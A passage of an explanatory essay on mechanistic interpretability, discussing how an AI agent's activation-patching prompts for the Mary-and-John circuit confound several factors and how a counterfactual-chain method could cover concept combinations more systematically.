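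This comparison doesn't settle whether the agent's prompts were useful, partly because Claude could give one of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without providing any data, it listed the heads and their functions. But its explanations also depended on the experimental results, since they became much worse when the researchers replaced most of those results with noise.

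The agent's published prompts also change several factors at once. To test whether a head responds only to verbs of giving, it wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". This prompt differs from the sentence about Mary and John in its verb, names and place, and its subject is the first person named instead of the second. Patching from this prompt into the Mary and John sentence would confound the effect of the verb with the effect of the subject's position.

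*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) addresses coverage more directly. Its method has a model change one concept in a text and as little else as possible, and generates enough variants to cover more combinations of concepts. The resulting graphs describe how concepts in the text affect a model's predictions, but don't show what information the model's components carry. For patching, an agent could name the factors and write a template, and a short program could then fill in every combination.
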